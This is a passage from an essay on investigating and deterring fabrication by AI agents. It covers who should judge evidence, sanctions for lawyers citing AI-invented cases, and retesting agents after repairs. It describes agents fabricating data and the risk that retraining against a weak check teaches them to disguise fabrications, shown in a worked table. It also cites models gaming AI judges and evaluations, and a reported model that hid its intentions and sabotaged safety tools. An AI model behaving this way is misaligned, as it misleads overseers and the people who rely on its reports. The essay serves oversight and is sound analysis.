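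Outsiders can be biased in the other direction. A competing company would like to find a lot of fabrication, and so would a researcher who wants a striking result. Outsiders also know less about the system than the company being investigated, which can usually search its logs faster and may be the only party allowed to see them.

A reasonable compromise is to let the company or team that runs the agent collect the evidence, but have someone with no stake in the agent decide what it shows. That person should also decide how far to extend the search and give written reasons for closing a case. For a small internal report, a colleague from another department is enough. If the report affected patients or a court case, someone outside the organisation should decide. Publishing the evidence, as Anthropic did with the edited transcript, lets others check the conclusion.

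A copy of the agent shouldn't judge the case. People whose work or words are at stake should be able to appeal, including a researcher who used the agent honestly and is now accused because of it.

### Penalties for people

A journalist caught inventing stories usually loses their job, as Blair and Stephen Glass did. This severe penalty may deter people who expect to be caught, but it does little to deter those who don't, or who are unaware that their work is false.

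The number of known court filings with invented citations has grown every year, and Liu and colleagues quote US courts that imposed harsher penalties because "lesser sanctions have been insufficient to deter the conduct". The growth alone doesn't prove that sanctions have no effect. Many more people now use AI to write legal documents, so the share of filings with invented cases could have fallen while the number rose.

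But sanctions can't work well on many of the people involved. Litigants without a lawyer are often unaware that AI can invent a case, and they lack access to the commercial databases that would help them look cases up. Lawyers know the risk, but some have told judges they didn't have time to check. It is fairer to punish a lawyer who files citations without opening them than a litigant who didn't know AI could invent them.

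An organisation should likewise penalise employees who hide an agent's fabrication or skip a required check, not those who report a problem in their own work. If the first person to admit that their report cites an invented survey loses a bonus, the next may delete the sentence without telling anyone, and nobody would know to check the agent's other reports.

### Retraining the model

A developer can retrain a model that fabricates, though the model has no career to lose, as a journalist or scientist does. In reinforcement learning, software scores a model's outputs and adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. If the score includes a check for fabrication, the model learns to avoid what the check catches. But a fabrication that passes the check scores as well as an honest result, and may score better than admitting that the data were missing.

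Suppose an agent produces 100 fabrications, typing 50 straight into its reports and simulating the other 50 with a program. A quick check catches 90% of the typed ones and 10% of the simulated ones. The table shows two possible results of retraining the agent against that check.

| | Typed | Simulated | Total | Caught by the quick check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 50 | 50 | 100 | 50 |
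| The agent fabricates less | 5 | 45 | 50 | 9 |
| The agent simulates instead of typing | 0 | 100 | 100 | 10 |

In both cases, the number of fabrications caught falls by at least 80%. But in the second case, the agent fabricates as often as before, and the quick check can't show this. To detect it, the overseer would have to trace a random sample of results back to the original data.

It isn't clear how often retraining has this effect on fabrication, but there is evidence of related problems. Nguyen and Bagci cite research in which a model that keeps revising its work for an AI judge drifts towards what the judge rewards, even without retraining, and other work showing that research agents can game an evaluation they control. In November 2025 Anthropic reported on an experimental model that exploited flaws in its training tasks, then hid its intentions and sabotaged safety tools, according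 to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*.

This doesn't mean that developers should avoid training against fabrication. Nguyen and Bagci also cite targeted verification as a remedy for this kind of gaming, and in their tests of where to place a check, no agent altered a recipe to justify a wrong number. But they didn't train the agents against the check, so the result doesn't show how agents would behave after such training.

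A developer can reduce the risk by training with checks against the raw data and by rewarding an agent for reporting that a task is impossible. The developer should keep at least one thorough check out of the training, so that they can still use it to measure what the training changed. Most organisations that use agents can't retrain them, but they can repair a broken tool, remove pressure to finish from the instructions, or stop using the agent for that kind of task.

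After any of these repairs, the overseer should repeat the task that went wrong and also try similar tasks that the agent hasn't seen. If the agent used to fabricate in 20% of runs and hasn't improved, it would produce 14 honest runs in a row only about 4% of the time. The overseer has to trace the data in each run instead of relying on a quick check.

Poynter reported that after Blair resigned, the publisher of the Times said he didn't want the paper to become a "police state" that suspected every employee. That is a good reason not to check an honest reporter's receipts every week, but it doesn't apply to an agent's log. An overseer can therefore investigate an agent on much weaker evidence than an editor would need to investigate a colleague. One unexplained number in an important report is enough reason to open the log.
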